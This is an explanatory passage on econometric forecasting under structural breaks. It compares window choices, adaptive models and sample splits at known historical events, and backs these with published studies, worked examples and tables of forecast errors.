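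A failure to reject the null of no break is weak evidence for keeping all the data. In the example with a known break date, a shift of 0.5 makes the full-sample average clearly worse than the post-break average, adding 0.17 to the MSFE rather than 0.05, yet the test detects the shift only about 26 percent of the time. A 5 percent significance level makes sense if dropping data unnecessarily is much worse than keeping data that should be dropped, but a forecaster has no obvious reason to think so.

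A forecaster can combine the full-sample and post-break forecasts instead of choosing one. Boot and Pick show that the best weights of Pesaran and colleagues are equivalent to giving the full-sample forecast a weight of 1/(1 + ζ) and the post-break forecast the rest, where ζ is the squared ratio of the true shift to its standard error. The full-sample forecast gets half the weight when δ is 0.25, which makes ζ equal to 1, and a fifth when δ is 0.5. When the break's date and size are estimated, the combination is more accurate than the post-break forecast in nearly all of Boot and Pick's simulations, but less accurate than the full-sample forecast after a small break.

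### Inflation forecasts after the early 1980s

All these methods need some data from after the break, and a forecaster has very little of it just after the break. In *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, Hännikäinen (2016) studied this situation using US inflation, which fell sharply in the early 1980s. The model predicted quarterly inflation in the GDP deflator, a broad price index, from the previous quarter's rate. Using the figures available at the time of each forecast, Hännikäinen compared an expanding window starting in 1965 with methods that favour recent data.

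The table shows how much larger each method's root mean squared error (the square root of the MSFE) was than the expanding window's. The forecasts are of the first published inflation figures and come from models estimated on the latest data available at the time.

| Method | 10 quarters from mid-1982 | 20 quarters from mid-1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling window of 20 quarters | 53% | 9% |
| Rolling window of 40 quarters | 35% | 10% |
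| Slowly declining weights | 10% | 0% |
| Quickly declining weights | 43% | 0% |
| Average of all windows | 22% | 3% |

In all the versions Hännikäinen tried for the first ten quarters, including forecasts of revised figures, the alternatives' errors were 7.5 to 52.9 percent larger. Hännikäinen's explanation is that, shortly after a break, the variance of estimates from a short sample does more harm than the bias from old data.

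Inflation's earlier history may also have helped the expanding window. In mid-1982, a 20-quarter window covered almost only the high inflation of the late 1970s and early 1980s, while the expanding window also included the lower inflation of the 1960s. As in the example with two breaks, the oldest data may have been closer to the new regime than the data just before the break. If so, the result provides little evidence about breaks that move a series into a regime unlike any in its past.

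The evidence is also limited to ten forecasts from one episode, and Hännikäinen chose the starting date by looking for an unusual value in a plot of the series. The advantage had mostly disappeared after 20 quarters, and it depended on the model. When Hännikäinen forecast the change in inflation instead of its level and scored the forecasts against revised figures, most of the alternatives beat the expanding window. For GDP growth after the autumn of 2008, the differences were smaller, and averaging over all windows was about as accurate as the expanding window.

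In simulated series with a break just before the first forecast, the expanding window was the most accurate method in about half the cases. It did badly when the coefficient on the previous value changed a lot. When that coefficient rose from 0.25 to 0.75, the best alternative reduced the root mean squared error by up to 18 percent.

The choice of data can matter as much as the length of the window. The early figures in a series have been revised many times, but the latest ones have not. Hännikäinen therefore also estimated the models using only figures as first published, so that the estimation data resembled the latest observation, from which each forecast starts. With an expanding window, which keeps all the earlier years, this reduced errors in forecasting the first published figures by 4 percent for inflation and 14 percent for GDP growth.

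## Do adaptive models forecast better than fixed subsamples?

To cut the sample at a break, analysts need to know when the break happened, and their estimates of the date are often wrong. Adaptive methods don't need a date, because they give recent data more influence than old data whether or not a break has happened. This makes their forecasts somewhat less accurate when nothing changes. Compared with a model fitted to all the data, adaptive methods have forecast large sets of economic series better in some countries and decades and worse in others. The average differences are mostly small.

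### How adaptive methods follow change

In a rolling window, each observation has full weight until it drops out. **Exponential weighting** keeps every observation but lowers its weight by the same percentage each period. With a decay of 0.95, a forecaster updates an estimated mean like this:

new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × latest observation

If the old estimate of mean growth is 4 percent and growth this year is 2 percent, the new estimate is 3.9 percent. This year's figure has a weight of 5 percent, last year's 4.75 percent and the figure from 20 years ago 1.8 percent.

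**A time-varying-parameter model** usually assumes that each coefficient follows a random walk. The forecaster estimates its path with the Kalman filter, a procedure that updates both the estimate and its margin of error. For the equation yₜ₊₁ = βₜxₜ + εₜ₊₁, it works as follows:

1. Take the variance of the latest estimate of β and add the variance of one random step, since β may have moved. Call the sum P.
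2. Multiply the estimate by the predictor x to get the forecast.
3. When the outcome arrives, compute the forecast error.
4. Change the estimate of β by the error times the gain, which is Px/(Px² + error variance).
5. Lower the variance of the estimate to P × (1 − gain × x), because the new observation has added information, and start again.

Suppose P is 0.04, the error variance is 1 and the forecast was 1 point too low. If the predictor x is 2, the gain is 0.07, so the estimate of β rises by 0.07. If x is 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.004, because an error contains little information about β when the predictor is close to zero. Many versions of the model also let the error variance drift (stochastic volatility). If the error variance has risen to 4, the same error with x at 2 raises the estimate by 0.02, so an error of a given size changes the coefficients less in turbulent years.

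Regime-switching models can react faster. Suppose growth averages 3 percent in expansions and −1 percent in recessions, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both. A forecaster who put the probability of a recession this year at 10 percent then learns that growth was −1 percent. This figure is 7.4 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, so the probability rises to 45 percent. If a recession has a 50 percent chance of continuing and an expansion has a 10 percent chance of ending, the probability of a recession next year is 28 percent and the growth forecast is 1.9 percent. The model can adjust this quickly because it already contains both averages, but it cannot adjust to a new average that is not among its regimes.

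**Models of the break process** estimate how often breaks happen and how large they are, and allow for future breaks. If a regime has a 98 percent chance of surviving each quarter, the chance of a break within two years is 15 percent. *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) explains how such models differ in their assumptions about the next regime. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann draw its coefficients from a distribution based on all past regimes, while Koop and Potter centre the distribution on the latest one. If mean growth was 5, 4 and 2 percent in three successive regimes, the first approach implies about 3.7 percent after another break and the second implies 2 percent. Giordani and Kohn instead let the coefficients take a random step each period with some probability. A probability of 1 gives a time-varying-parameter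 model, and a probability of 0 gives fixed coefficients.

**Intercept correction** is much simpler. As Rossi describes it, the forecaster adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. In the earlier growth equation, the outdated constant made every forecast 1 point too high. The correction removes this error from the second year onwards, but it also adds last year's noise to the forecast:

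| Share of the latest error added | MSFE if the error variance is 1 | MSFE if the error variance is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Half | 1.50 | 5.25 |
| All | 2.00 | 8.00 |

Averaging the forecasts from all window lengths also favours recent data, because the latest observation is in every window and the oldest is only in the longest. If each forecast is the mean of its window and the windows run from 1 to 100 observations, the latest observation gets 5.2 percent of the weight and the oldest 0.01 percent. Averages over different models usually weight the models equally or in inverse proportion to their past MSFEs. Under inverse weighting, models with MSFEs of 1 and 1.5 get 60 and 40 percent. Rossi also describes methods that search for past periods resembling the present and use them to make or adjust the forecast. Selecting data by similarity instead of age suits recurring regimes.

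### One level shift, several methods

An exponentially weighted mean with a decay of 0.95 has a variance of 0.05/1.95, or 1/39, times the error variance. It is therefore as precise as an equal-weighted average of 39 observations, so a 39-period rolling window is a fair comparison. The next table shows how much of a shift in the mean is still missing from each estimate. The expanding window includes 80 observations from before the shift.

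| Periods since the shift | Exponential weights | 39-period rolling window | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | 60% | 74% | 89% |
| 20 | 36% | 49% | 80% |
| 31 | 20% | 21% | 72% |
| 39 | 14% | 0% | 67% |
| 60 | 5% | 0% | 57% |

If mean growth falls from 4 to 2 percent, the three estimates after 20 years are 2.7, 3.0 and 3.6 percent. The rolling window contains no data from before the shift after 39 periods, while exponential weighting always gives such data some weight. But exponential weighting adjusts faster at first, when the errors are largest, so its squared bias summed over all forecasts after the shift is about a quarter smaller than the rolling window's.

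The next table compares these estimates with a fixed subsample that starts at the true break date. It shows how much each method adds to the MSFE 20 periods after the shift, with an error variance of 1.

| Shift in the mean | Exponential weights | Rolling window | Last 20 observations only | All 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
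| 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.085 | 0.050 | 0.170 |
| 1 | 0.154 | 0.263 | 0.050 | 0.650 |

After a large shift with a known date, the fixed subsample is clearly best. After a shift of 0.25, the exponential weights do better than both cutting the sample and keeping all of it. Their result is close to the 0.030 achieved with the best possible weights, which require knowing the date and size of the shift.

The results are different when breaks keep happening. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2011), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, derive the MSFE for a series whose mean shifts at random dates by random amounts. Suppose there are 200 observations, a 5 percent chance of a shift each period, and shifts with the same standard deviation as the errors. By their formulas, the shifts add about 3.4 to the MSFE of an expanding window, 1.3 to that of an average over all windows, 0.7 to that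 of a 39-period rolling window, and 0.5 to that of exponential weighting with a decay of 0.95.

This ranking depends on the shifts accumulating, which lets the mean move arbitrarily far. Eklund and colleagues also consider a series in which each new mean varies around the same long-run average. For such a series, expanding windows, long rolling windows and averages over windows are equally accurate in long samples.

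### What a decay of 0.95 assumes

Exponential weighting is the best forecasting method for a mean that follows a random walk, if the forecaster picks the right decay. Let the mean move by ηₜ each period, and let each observation be the mean plus noise εₜ. The change in the series is then

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = ηₜ + εₜ − εₜ₋₁

As Hirano and Wright (2018) note in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, this is equivalent to a moving-average model, in which the change equals uₜ − θuₜ₋₁. Here u is the one-period forecast error and θ is the decay. Both expressions must imply the same variance and the same covariance between neighbouring changes. In the first, the variance is var(η) + 2var(ε) and the covariance is −var(ε). In the second, they are (1 + θ²)var(u) and −θvar(u). Let q be the ratio of drift variance to noise variance, var(η)/var(ε). Dividing each variance by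 the size of its covariance gives

q + 2 = (1 + θ²)/θ, and therefore q = (1 − θ)²/θ

When θ is 0.95, q is 0.0025/0.95, or about 0.0026. The last column of the next table shows what this means for annual growth if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

| Decay | Equally precise average | Assumed ratio q | Typical change in mean growth over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 199 observations | 0.0001 | 0.1 points |
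| 0.95 | 39 | 0.0026 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 0.13 | 3.6 |

A forecaster who uses a decay of 0.95 thus assumes that mean growth typically changes by half a point in 25 years. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, cite a standard recommendation that the latest observation should have a weight of 0.05 to 0.3, which means a decay of 0.95 to 0.7. The assumed drift variance is almost fifty times larger with a decay of 0.7 than with 0.95. An adaptive model therefore also contains a choice, which readers may notice less easily than a break date.

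The forecaster can estimate q from the data instead, but small amounts of drift are hard to measure. Hirano and Wright show that even when the mean drifts, choosing the decay by cross-validation sometimes gives all observations equal weight, as if the mean were constant.

### Results on real series

James Stock and Mark Watson made an early large comparison in 1996. It covered 76 monthly US series and 16 types of model, including time-varying-parameter models. The adaptive models often forecast better, but usually only slightly.

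Bauwens and colleagues compared more recent models on 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series from 1959 to 2011, with forecasts starting in 1980. For each quarterly series, they tried eight models with explicit breaks or drift and seven simpler ones. Four of the simpler models used rolling windows, two used expanding windows, and one had a drifting mean and changing volatility.

A break model gave the most accurate point forecasts one quarter ahead for 85 percent of the quarterly series, although the eight break models made up only 53 percent of the candidates. But their lead over the best simple model was usually below 5 percent and not significant on average. The Giordani-Kohn models ranked first most often, for 12 of the 39 series, but choosing them for that reason would have been very risky because their forecasts for a few series were far off. Even without these extreme cases, they were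 less accurate on average than the other break models, though not significantly so.

When Bauwens and colleagues instead scored the models by the probability each gave to the actual outcome, the ranking reversed, and the simpler models won for about 80 percent of the quarterly series and nearly all the monthly ones. Most of these wins went to rolling windows, which also adapt. Expanding windows won for 21 percent of the quarterly series one quarter ahead, although they made up only 13 percent of the candidates. Bauwens and colleagues found no model they could recommend for all series.

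Eklund and colleagues studied 94 British and 97 American quarterly series. In one method, which they call monitoring, the forecaster tests for a break every quarter, using critical values that allow for repeated testing. After detecting a break, the forecaster waits a few quarters and then moves gradually from the full-sample forecast to one based on post-break data. The table gives the average root MSFE relative to that of a model estimated on all past data, so values below 1 are improvements.

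| Method | UK 1992–99 | UK 2000–08 | US 1975–86 | US 1986–97 | US 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (40 quarters) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rolling window of 40 quarters | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over all windows | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Exponential weights, decay 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Average of decays 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.31 |

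Adaptation helped more in Britain than in the United States. A break test on the full sample found breaks in 33 of the 94 British series but only 6 of the 97 US series. Even in Britain, much of the average gain came from large improvements in a minority of series. In the 1990s, averaging over windows was significantly better than using the full sample for 17 British series and significantly worse for one. In the United States from 1975 to 1986, it was significantly better for none and significantly worse for 12.

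These comparisons use one equation per series. D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone instead modeled three main macroeconomic series jointly, using a vector autoregression (VAR) with time-varying parameters. Rossi reports that such models performed well out of sample, but success with three series is weak evidence about others.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) examined how certain such gains are. It compared a VAR with time-varying parameters and volatility to the same model with both held constant. The models forecast US output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate up to eight quarters ahead, from 1991 to 2019. The gains in the next table are percentage reductions in average squared error or, for forecasts of the whole distribution, in a similar score.

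| Forecast | Estimated gain | 90% confidence band |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecasts, all variables and horizons | 1.8% | −14.4% to 18% |
| Whole distribution, all variables and horizons | 6.2% | −2.3% to 14.7% |
| Point forecasts, all variables, one quarter ahead | 13.4% | 0.3% to 26.5% |
| Output growth, one quarter ahead | 5.4% | −12% to 22.7% |
| Federal funds rate, one quarter ahead | 32.2% | 11.1% to 53.2% |

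Nearly thirty years of forecasts are thus consistent with anything from an 18 percent overall improvement in point forecasts to a 14 percent loss. The evidence for a benefit is stronger at short horizons, especially for the federal funds rate. Pohle and colleagues widened their bands to allow for comparisons across many horizons and several variables. Without this correction, eight independent 90 percent intervals would all contain the true values only 43 percent of the time.

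The constant model in this comparison also adapts, because Pohle and colleagues estimated both models on rolling windows of 120 quarters, using the first 48 only to set the priors. The results therefore measure what drifting parameters and volatility add to a rolling window, which may be less than they would add to a model estimated on all the data. The results also don't separate the effect of drifting coefficients from that of changing volatility. The larger gain in forecasting the whole distribution suggests that volatility matters, because a model with constant volatility will give forecast intervals that are too wide in calm years and too narrow in turbulent ones. Changing volatility may also explain why short rolling windows did so well on the probability score in Bauwens and colleagues' study.

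### Noise, delay and the choice of settings

Critics object that adaptive models mistake noise for change and yet respond slowly to a sudden shift. Making a model respond faster usually makes it more sensitive to noise, as a simulation by Eklund and colleagues illustrates. They made forecasts for 50 periods, with a shift in the constant after the first ten. The table again shows the root MSFE relative to using all past data.

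| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 0.8 | Shift of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Rolling window of 20 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Rolling window of 60 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Exponential weights, decay 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Average of decays 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

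The fast decays raise the error by a quarter when there is no shift, and even after a shift of 1.6 they do no better than a decay of 0.95. Monitoring is safe but improves forecasts little, because it detects small breaks late or not at all. Averaging over windows raises the error by 1 percent in a stable series and achieves much of the possible improvement after a shift. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a break is coming could reasonably accept that increase.

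Persistent errors make it harder to tell noise from drift in the mean. Hirano and Wright simulated series of 100 observations with a constant mean and estimated the decay by maximum likelihood. When the errors were independent with a variance of 1, the squared error of the estimated mean averaged 0.02. When each error had a correlation of 0.7 with the previous one, it averaged 0.15, although the variance of the errors was only 0.18. The estimated mean was hardly better than the latest observation, because the method treated every run of high or low values as a movement in the mean.

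However, Hirano and Wright scored the estimate of the mean rather than a forecast of the next observation. If errors persist, a high value this quarter makes a high value next quarter more likely, so following the latest data may not harm forecasts one quarter ahead. It is much more likely to harm forecasts several years ahead.

Other evidence is less favourable to simple adaptive methods than the British results are. In a study of small VARs quoted by Eklund and colleagues, Clark and McCracken found that fixed rolling windows and exponential weighting were consistently among the worst methods. Model averaging and Bayesian shrinkage, which uses a prior to pull coefficients towards simple values, were consistently among the best. A VAR has many coefficients, so using less data harms it more than it harms an equation with one predictor.

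Time-varying-parameter models have a similar problem. An equation with ten predictors requires the forecaster to estimate ten unobserved paths, which Eklund and colleagues consider demanding by most standards. Drift in the estimated parameters may also mean that the equation is wrong. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues showed that fitting a linear model to a nonlinear economy can produce such drift, and leaving out predictors may do so too. Rossi reports that when Groen, Paap and Ravazzolo allowed for breaks in their inflation forecasting models, the models needed far fewer predictors. She concludes that a large set of predictors can substitute for time-varying parameters.

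The strongest objection to using adaptive models as evidence is that an analyst can vary the decay, the window length, the prior on the amount of drift and the list of coefficients that may drift, and then report the version that forecast best. This resembles searching over break dates or split points, but it is harder to correct for because nobody can list all the possible priors. An analyst can use Rossi and Inoue's tests to correct for a search over window lengths alone.

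Averaging forecasts over all windows removes the need to choose a window length. The analyst can choose other settings at each date using only earlier data, so that the simulated forecasts reflect any bad choices. But the analyst can still search over rules for choosing them.

### Rules for choosing the window

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, propose such a rule for coefficients that drift smoothly. At each date, the forecaster does the following:

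1. Test whether the coefficients are constant. If the test does not reject, use all the data.
2. If it rejects, choose a preliminary window by cross-validation. Fit the equation to this window with coefficients that follow straight lines over time, and take the end points of the lines as the current coefficients.
3. Compute forecasts from rolling windows of many lengths, and use the length whose forecast is closest to the one implied by the coefficients from step 2.

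The straight lines help because an ordinary rolling estimate reflects a coefficient's average over the window, which is out of date if the coefficient has been rising or falling steadily. The forecaster may not want to use the forecast implied by step 2 directly, because in Inoue and colleagues' simulations, other forecasts based on straight-line coefficients often did well one period ahead but tended to do poorly two periods ahead.

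Inoue and colleagues prove that with smooth drift, the best window grows in proportion to the two-thirds power of the sample size. Doubling the data therefore lengthens the best window by only 59 percent. In practice, they searched for the best window between 1.5 and 4 times this power, which is 51 to 137 quarters for a sample of 200.

Inoue and colleagues tested their rule for choosing the window length on US data from 1984 to 2014, against a fixed window of 40 quarters. For output growth one quarter ahead, the rule often reduced the root MSFE, by 1.3 to 7.7 percent. For inflation, it rarely beat the fixed window at short horizons, which they attribute to more stable coefficients. It also did less well in the recession of 2007 to 2009, which contained an extreme value that the rule is not designed to handle. They add that a single window length may not suit an equation whose coefficients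 drift in different ways.

Part of the gain for output growth may have come from using more data rather than adapting better, because the rule often allows windows much longer than 40 quarters. A comparison with the full sample would help to settle this. Hirano and Wright make one for a broader set of 210 quarterly US series, which they forecast one quarter ahead using data from 1959 to 2017. They use each method to choose the estimation window again for every forecast.

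They also propose a variant of cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation scores each starting date over a short recent period, so luck can easily decide which date scores best. Their variant averages the starting dates, giving more weight to dates that gave better forecasts. Suppose the only candidates are 1960 and 1980, and the total squared error for 1980 is larger by two error variances. Then 1980 gets 37 percent as much weight as 1960, and the window starts in 1965.

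| How the forecaster chose the window | Average root MSFE relative to all data | Median | Share of series for which the method was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at a single estimated break | 1.037 | 1.032 | 3% |
| Cut at the last break, if any | 1.000 | 1.000 | 48% |
| Cross-validation | 1.017 | 1.021 | 7% |
| Inoue and colleagues' rule | 1.003 | 1.011 | 10% |
| Averaged starting dates | 0.995 | 1.004 | 13% |

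Always cutting the sample at an estimated break does worst, with errors 3.7 percent larger than those from using all the data. The method in the second row first chooses the number of breaks using a criterion that penalises each additional one. It is often the best method because it found no break in 68 percent of the series and therefore kept all the data. Averaging the starting dates improves the forecasts by half a percent on average but makes them slightly worse for the typical series.

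In Hirano and Wright's simulations, which again used 100 observations and an error variance of 1, the best method depended on whether the mean shifted once or drifted. When the mean shifted by 1 halfway through the series, cutting the sample at a single estimated break added 0.02 to the MSFE, Inoue and colleagues' rule added 0.04, and exponential weights with an estimated decay added 0.06. When the mean drifted in random steps with a standard deviation of 0.1, cutting the sample added 0.15, the rule added 0.14, and exponential weights added 0.12.

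## When can a split at a known event be defended?

Methods that estimate a break date from the data lose accuracy when the estimate is wrong. An analyst who takes the date from history avoids this loss if the date is right and the series did not influence the choice. Hansen doubts that analysts meet the second condition, and advises them to resist "the natural impulse to split the sample at some known important date". This is a sensible default, but some dates are much easier to defend than others.

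### What a fixed date offers

The main advantage of splitting at a known event is power. Suppose the mean of a 100-year series shifts after year 40, and the shift is three times the standard error of the difference between the averages before and after. To detect the shift, a test at a date fixed in advance requires a t-statistic of 1.96, while a search over all dates requires about 2.95, the square root of the sup-Wald critical value of 8.7.

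| Test | Chance of detecting the shift |
|---|---|
| Fixed date, year 40 (correct) | 85% |
| Fixed date, year 50 | 69% |
| Fixed date, year 65 | 44% |
| Search over all dates | At least 52% |

The last figure is a minimum because a search can also reject at neighbouring dates. A fixed date ten years off probably still does better than the search, but one 25 years off does worse.

Readers can also check a split at a single date. Those who doubt 1973 can repeat the test with 1970, whereas few can judge whether a prior on the amount of drift was reasonable. This check is useful only if the analyst also discloses less visible choices, such as the first year of data and any years left out.

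The result is two estimates and the difference between them, which makes it easy to read. The difference needs its own standard error, because a predictor can be significant in one period and insignificant in the other even when the two estimates do not differ significantly.

Finally, splitting at a known event does not require the analyst to assume a model of how the relationship changes. Such a model can make abrupt changes look gradual, as Roley and Wheatley (1990) show in *Temporal Variation in the Interest-Rate Response to Money Announcements*. They studied how US interest rates reacted when the weekly money-supply figure was higher than expected. Other researchers had estimated this reaction with a random-walk model, obtained a smooth path and concluded that the Federal Reserve had gained credibility gradually. Roley and Wheatley simulated data with three abrupt shifts, and the same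 kind of model again produced a smooth path.

An analyst who splits the sample at a known event has to assume that the relationship was constant within each subsample. Roley and Wheatley checked this for the four periods they used. They found no drift in the reaction of the federal funds rate within any period, and significant drift in the reaction of Treasury bill yields only in the earliest one.

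### Five conditions

A split at a known event is defensible if it meets these conditions:

1. The date comes from a source other than the series.
2. The event plausibly changed the relationship, and not only the size of the shocks.
3. Both parts are long enough to be informative.
4. The analyst recorded the date before knowing the results, or corrects for the search.
5. The conclusion survives moving the date.

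Documents written at the time are the best source for a date. For *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, Romer and Romer (2023) read the records of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings from 1946 to 2016, looking for changes of policy that were not reactions to the state of output. Their rules are to know exactly what to look for, to read the whole record with equal care, to have several people read the same documents and to write out the evidence for each date. They found ten changes. A list drawn up from memory would probably have omitted the one in August 1978, which other historians have mostly passed over, perhaps because the recession that many people expected in 1979 did not come.

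If an event only made the shocks larger, the analyst should allow for a larger error variance instead of splitting the sample. But it is often impossible to tell from the data whether the coefficients changed too. Hansen simulated US output growth with a coefficient and an error variance that both changed in 1930 and 1948, by the amounts he had estimated from the split samples. His test for a change in the coefficient rejected constancy in 11 percent of samples, the same rate as when nothing had changed.

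The analyst therefore needs a reason for the split that comes from outside the data and, ideally, predicts what the change should look like. Roley and Wheatley had such a reason for separating October 1979 to October 1982 from other years. During that period, the Federal Reserve targeted bank reserves and let the federal funds rate move, so the rate should have reacted to money surprises then and not at other times. It did, rising by about 0.35 percentage points for a surprise of 1 percent.

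How long a subsample needs to be depends on the number of observations in it and the number of coefficients to estimate. Duffy and Engle-Warnick, in *Multiple Regimes in U.S. Monetary Policy?*, used one procedure without the usual minimum of 15 percent of the sample in each part. One of the periods it selected has four quarters of data for an equation with four coefficients, so the equation fits perfectly and its estimates are meaningless. Roley and Wheatley's shortest period lasted less than 16 months, but it contains about 69 weekly announcements, which is plenty for estimating one coefficient.

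Correcting for a search reduces power less if the analyst can list every date considered. With five candidates, testing each at the 1 percent level keeps the overall size below 5 percent and raises the critical t-statistic from 1.96 to 2.58, still well below 2.95. The list has to be complete, so the best way to compile it is by a rule, such as including every change of operating procedure that a central bank announced.

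If the subsample after the split contains only post-break data, starting it a few years later should widen the margin of error without shifting the estimate much. If the estimate keeps moving in one direction as the start moves later, the change was probably gradual or came later than the chosen date. Agreement between neighbouring dates is only weak reassurance because their subsamples share nearly all their data.

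Analysts who use several events can also leave them out one at a time. Romer and Romer estimate that a tightening of the kind they looked for leaves output 4.4 percent lower after nine quarters than it would otherwise have been. The peak effect remains highly significant whichever of the ten dates they leave out, though it is smallest without October 1979.

### Four dates compared

| Split | Date from outside the series? | Relationship changed? | Long enough? | Little room for a search? | Survives moving the date? |
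|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates from 1973 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, by a year or so |
| Change in how the data were built | Yes | Yes, in the data | Usually | Yes | Not needed if the records are exact |
| October 1979 | Yes | For policy, yes; for forecasts, unclear | Yes | No | Partly |
| 1945, because the war years fit badly | No | Not shown | Yes | No | Doubtful |

A split at the 1973 float can be defended because exchange rates moved much less before it. After the Second World War, most governments pegged their currencies to the US dollar. From late 1967 to August 1971, the Bank of England kept the pound between $2.38 and $2.42. A forecast of no change could be wrong by at most 4 cents, or less than 2 percent, so there was almost no movement for a model based on interest rates to explain. The major currencies were floating by March 1973, and between January and October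 1976 the pound fell by about a fifth.

Pressure in the currency markets helped to end the pegs, so the event was not independent of exchange rates. But analysts take the date from what governments announced, not from how well any model forecast. The date is not exact for every currency. Canada floated in 1970 and Britain in June 1972, so a careful study would use each country's own date.

The move to floating exchange rates is a good reason to begin the estimation sample in 1973, but it does not determine where the evaluation sample should begin. It also does not guarantee a stable relationship afterwards, since Rossi reports that the predictive ability of exchange-rate models is short-lived.

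A split can be defended at a date when, according to the statisticians' own documentation, the way the data were built changed. Economists long believed that the US economy became much more stable after the Second World War. Romer (1986), in *Is the Stabilization of the Postwar Economy a Figment of the Data?*, pointed out that the early index of industrial production is too volatile because it gives too much weight to materials and intermediate goods. When she constructed a postwar index by the old methods, less than half of the apparent stabilisation remained. A forecasting model would thus seem to become more accurate where the old and new data meet, even if the economy had not changed.

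Early estimates of gross national product have a similar fault. The economist Simon Kuznets assumed that GNP before 1909 moved one for one with commodity output, although services fluctuate much less. If GNP really moved by 0.6 percent for every 1 percent change in commodity output, the fluctuations in the old series are 1.67 times their true size, and the MSFE of a forecast that always predicts average growth is 2.8 times what it should be.

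Romer produced a smoother GNP series, but De Long (1988) objected that her estimates are artificially smooth because they omit movements in GNP that were unrelated to the data she used to estimate it. Either way, prewar and postwar figures are constructed differently, which justifies scoring forecasts separately on each but does not show that the economy changed. To investigate whether it did, an analyst can follow Romer's example by rebuilding the modern data with the old methods, then run the model on two equally poor series.

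On 6 October 1979, the Federal Reserve under its new chairman, Paul Volcker, announced a change in how it would control money growth. *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability* (Clarida, Gali and Gertler, 1998) estimates how the Federal Reserve set interest rates before and after that month, and finds that it responded much more strongly to expected inflation afterwards. Duffy and Engle-Warnick found the same date without using historical events to choose it. They estimated a rule that links the federal funds rate to inflation and to the gap between actual and potential output, and the largest change came right after the third quarter of 1979.

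However, when they allowed for the Federal Reserve's habit of adjusting rates gradually, the largest change came a year later. Historical evidence also supports that date. According to Romer and Romer, the Federal Reserve largely gave up its fight against inflation in mid-1980 and gradually resumed it from the end of that year, which led to a second major tightening in May 1981.

The Federal Reserve also announced changes of procedure in October 1982 and February 1984, and Roley and Wheatley found that Treasury bill yields reacted differently to money surprises after each one. When they searched for the three most likely break dates instead, they found March 1978, September 1979 and October 1982. Their simulations showed that such a search is unreliable and that these estimates are compatible with the announced dates. The data are therefore consistent with a break in February 1984, even though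 the search did not find one there.

A policy change also need not alter a forecasting relationship at the same time. Giacomini and Rossi (2006), in *How Stable is the Forecasting Performance of the Yield Curve*, found that forecasts of US output growth from the yield curve broke down under Volcker and under his two predecessors in the 1970s. The forecasts were more reliable in the early years of Alan Greenspan, who took over in 1987. A split in 1979 would therefore put failures on both sides and group Volcker's years with Greenspan's more reliable ones. October 1979 is a good place to split the sample when studying how the Federal Reserve set interest rates, but a study of output forecasts needs a separate argument for splitting there.

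Suppose an analyst discards all US output data up to 1945 because the model fits the war years badly. The choice of date then depends on the model's own errors, and that poor fit does not justify dropping the 1930s. If the war was a temporary shock, the analyst can discount the war years and keep the earlier ones.

Moving the date by one year may change the conclusion. A sample that starts in 1946 includes the 11.6 percent fall in output that year. If growth in the 79 years from 1947 to 2025 averaged 3 percent with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, 1946 would account for 30 percent of the squared deviations from 3 percent.

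A better reason for a split would often imply a different date. An analyst who thinks income tax withholding changed how shocks spread should split in 1943, and one who wants consistent official statistics has reason to start in 1947.

### Pre-specification when everyone knows the history

Medical researchers can register a trial before any patient takes the drug, but an economist who files a plan to split US output data at 1973 already knows that growth slowed afterwards. The filing date is therefore no evidence that the economist chose the split independently of the data. The plan can still fix choices whose consequences the economist does not know, such as the predictors, the estimation window and the treatment of extreme years.

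A plan is worth less the more its results follow from common knowledge. Everyone in the field knows that US inflation fell in the early 1980s, so a plan to test for a lower mean after 1982 is worth almost nothing. Few people know whether the default yield spread forecast output growth better before 1980 than after, so a plan to test that is worth more, unless the economist has read studies that already tested it.

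Waiting for new data is the only complete remedy, but it is slow. If a model's advantage is a fifth of the standard deviation of the loss differences, an analyst needs 196 forecasts, or 49 years of quarterly data, for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. New data may also contain no new cases. Romer and Romer extended their earlier study by almost 30 years and found no policy changes of the kind they were looking for after 1988.

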